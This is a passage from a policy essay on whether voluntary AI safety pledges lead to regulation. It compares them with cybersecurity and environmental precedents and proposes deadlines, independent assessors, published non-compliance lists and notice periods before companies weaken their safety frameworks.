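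The American record is less encouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the government spent a decade hoping insurers would collect data on cyberattacks before a 2022 law required operators of critical infrastructure to report them. The White House commitments of 2023 were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, but nobody set a date for that regulation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap for legislation that President Trump opposes.

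A pledge seems more likely to prepare the way for law if the government announces in advance when it will judge the results and what it will do if they are poor. Research on environmental programs is consistent with this, since the more effective ones seem to have depended partly on the threat of regulation.

Laws built on pledges can also have the same faults as the pledges. SB 53 requires companies to follow their safety frameworks but lets them write the frameworks, so the vaguest part of the voluntary system is now law. The EU's rules have a similar weakness because, according to Just Security, they require companies to reduce cybersecurity risks without specifying by how much.

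The complaint about unearned credit is harder to test, but the timing of recent pledges supports it. On December 4, 2026, the day after the accord's first deadlines became public, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others had signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. Companies and governments get favorable coverage when they announce a pledge, long before the public can tell whether the pledge deserved it.

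Not everyone objects to this sequence. Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, but acknowledges that it leaves questions unanswered. Even critics might prefer a weak pledge to nothing while Congress is deadlocked, and when an accord sets dates, they can check whether its signatories meet them.

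### Which changes have evidence behind them?

| Change | What an AI pledge could require | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dated, checkable duties | The auditor's findings, published by a set day | The strongest: companies in both fields responded to specific, visible requirements |
| A named outside assessor | Tests of models and safeguards by a body the company can't dismiss | Mixed: no detectable effect from audits of chemical companies' paperwork, but a good record among nuclear operators |
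| Public non-compliance | A list of each signer's due dates and missing reports | Indirect: vendors meet most of Project Zero's deadlines, and it publishes the misses |
| Notice before revision | 90 days' warning before a company weakens a promise | No direct test |
| A permanent home | A body that exists by law, with its own budget | Mainly the decline of CISA's program after its leaders left |

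Adding duties with deadlines is the easiest improvement. The accord's signers could agree on when each auditor must finish, which questions the auditor must answer and how much of the report to make public. There is evidence that such duties change what companies publish, but much less that they make products safer. The duties should therefore also cover measurable results, such as how often outside testers get past a model's weapons filters.

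How an outside assessment is done matters more than whether one is done. In work cited by *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Schuett warned that the high cost of pausing gives AI companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. An assessor could easily miss superficial compliance by only reading policies, and would have a better chance of noticing it by trying to break through the safeguards.

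The assessor also needs independence from the companies it judges. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and can fine or expel them. Such a body could charge every developer a fee and choose the evaluators, so no company would pick or pay its own. Without government supervision and the power to punish, it would more closely resemble the early Responsible Care program.

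Publishing non-compliance would take little work. CISA could have published a table listing each signer, the date it joined, the date its report was due, and a link to the report or the word "missing". For six AI companies, the table would fit on one page. The difficulty is political. An agency that recruits companies as volunteers may not want to embarrass them, so an outside body should maintain the table.

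A notice period would help people who rely on a company's promises. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework first and publish the change up to 30 days later. If the company had to announce the change 90 days beforehand, employees, customers and regulators could object while the old version still applied. The old version could also keep covering any model already in training, so a company couldn't drop a safeguard just as it became due. Companies should remain free to tighten safeguards immediately.

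A smaller step is for companies to publish a list of changes to their safety frameworks, as Anthropic already does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat unless the company explains the change.

Stricter terms might also lead companies to promise less, just as the software industry persuaded CISA to soften its pledge. This effect is smallest for duties a company can certainly perform, such as publishing a report on time, and largest for promises to pause. A government that wants companies to keep a promise to pause probably has to impose that duty on all of them.
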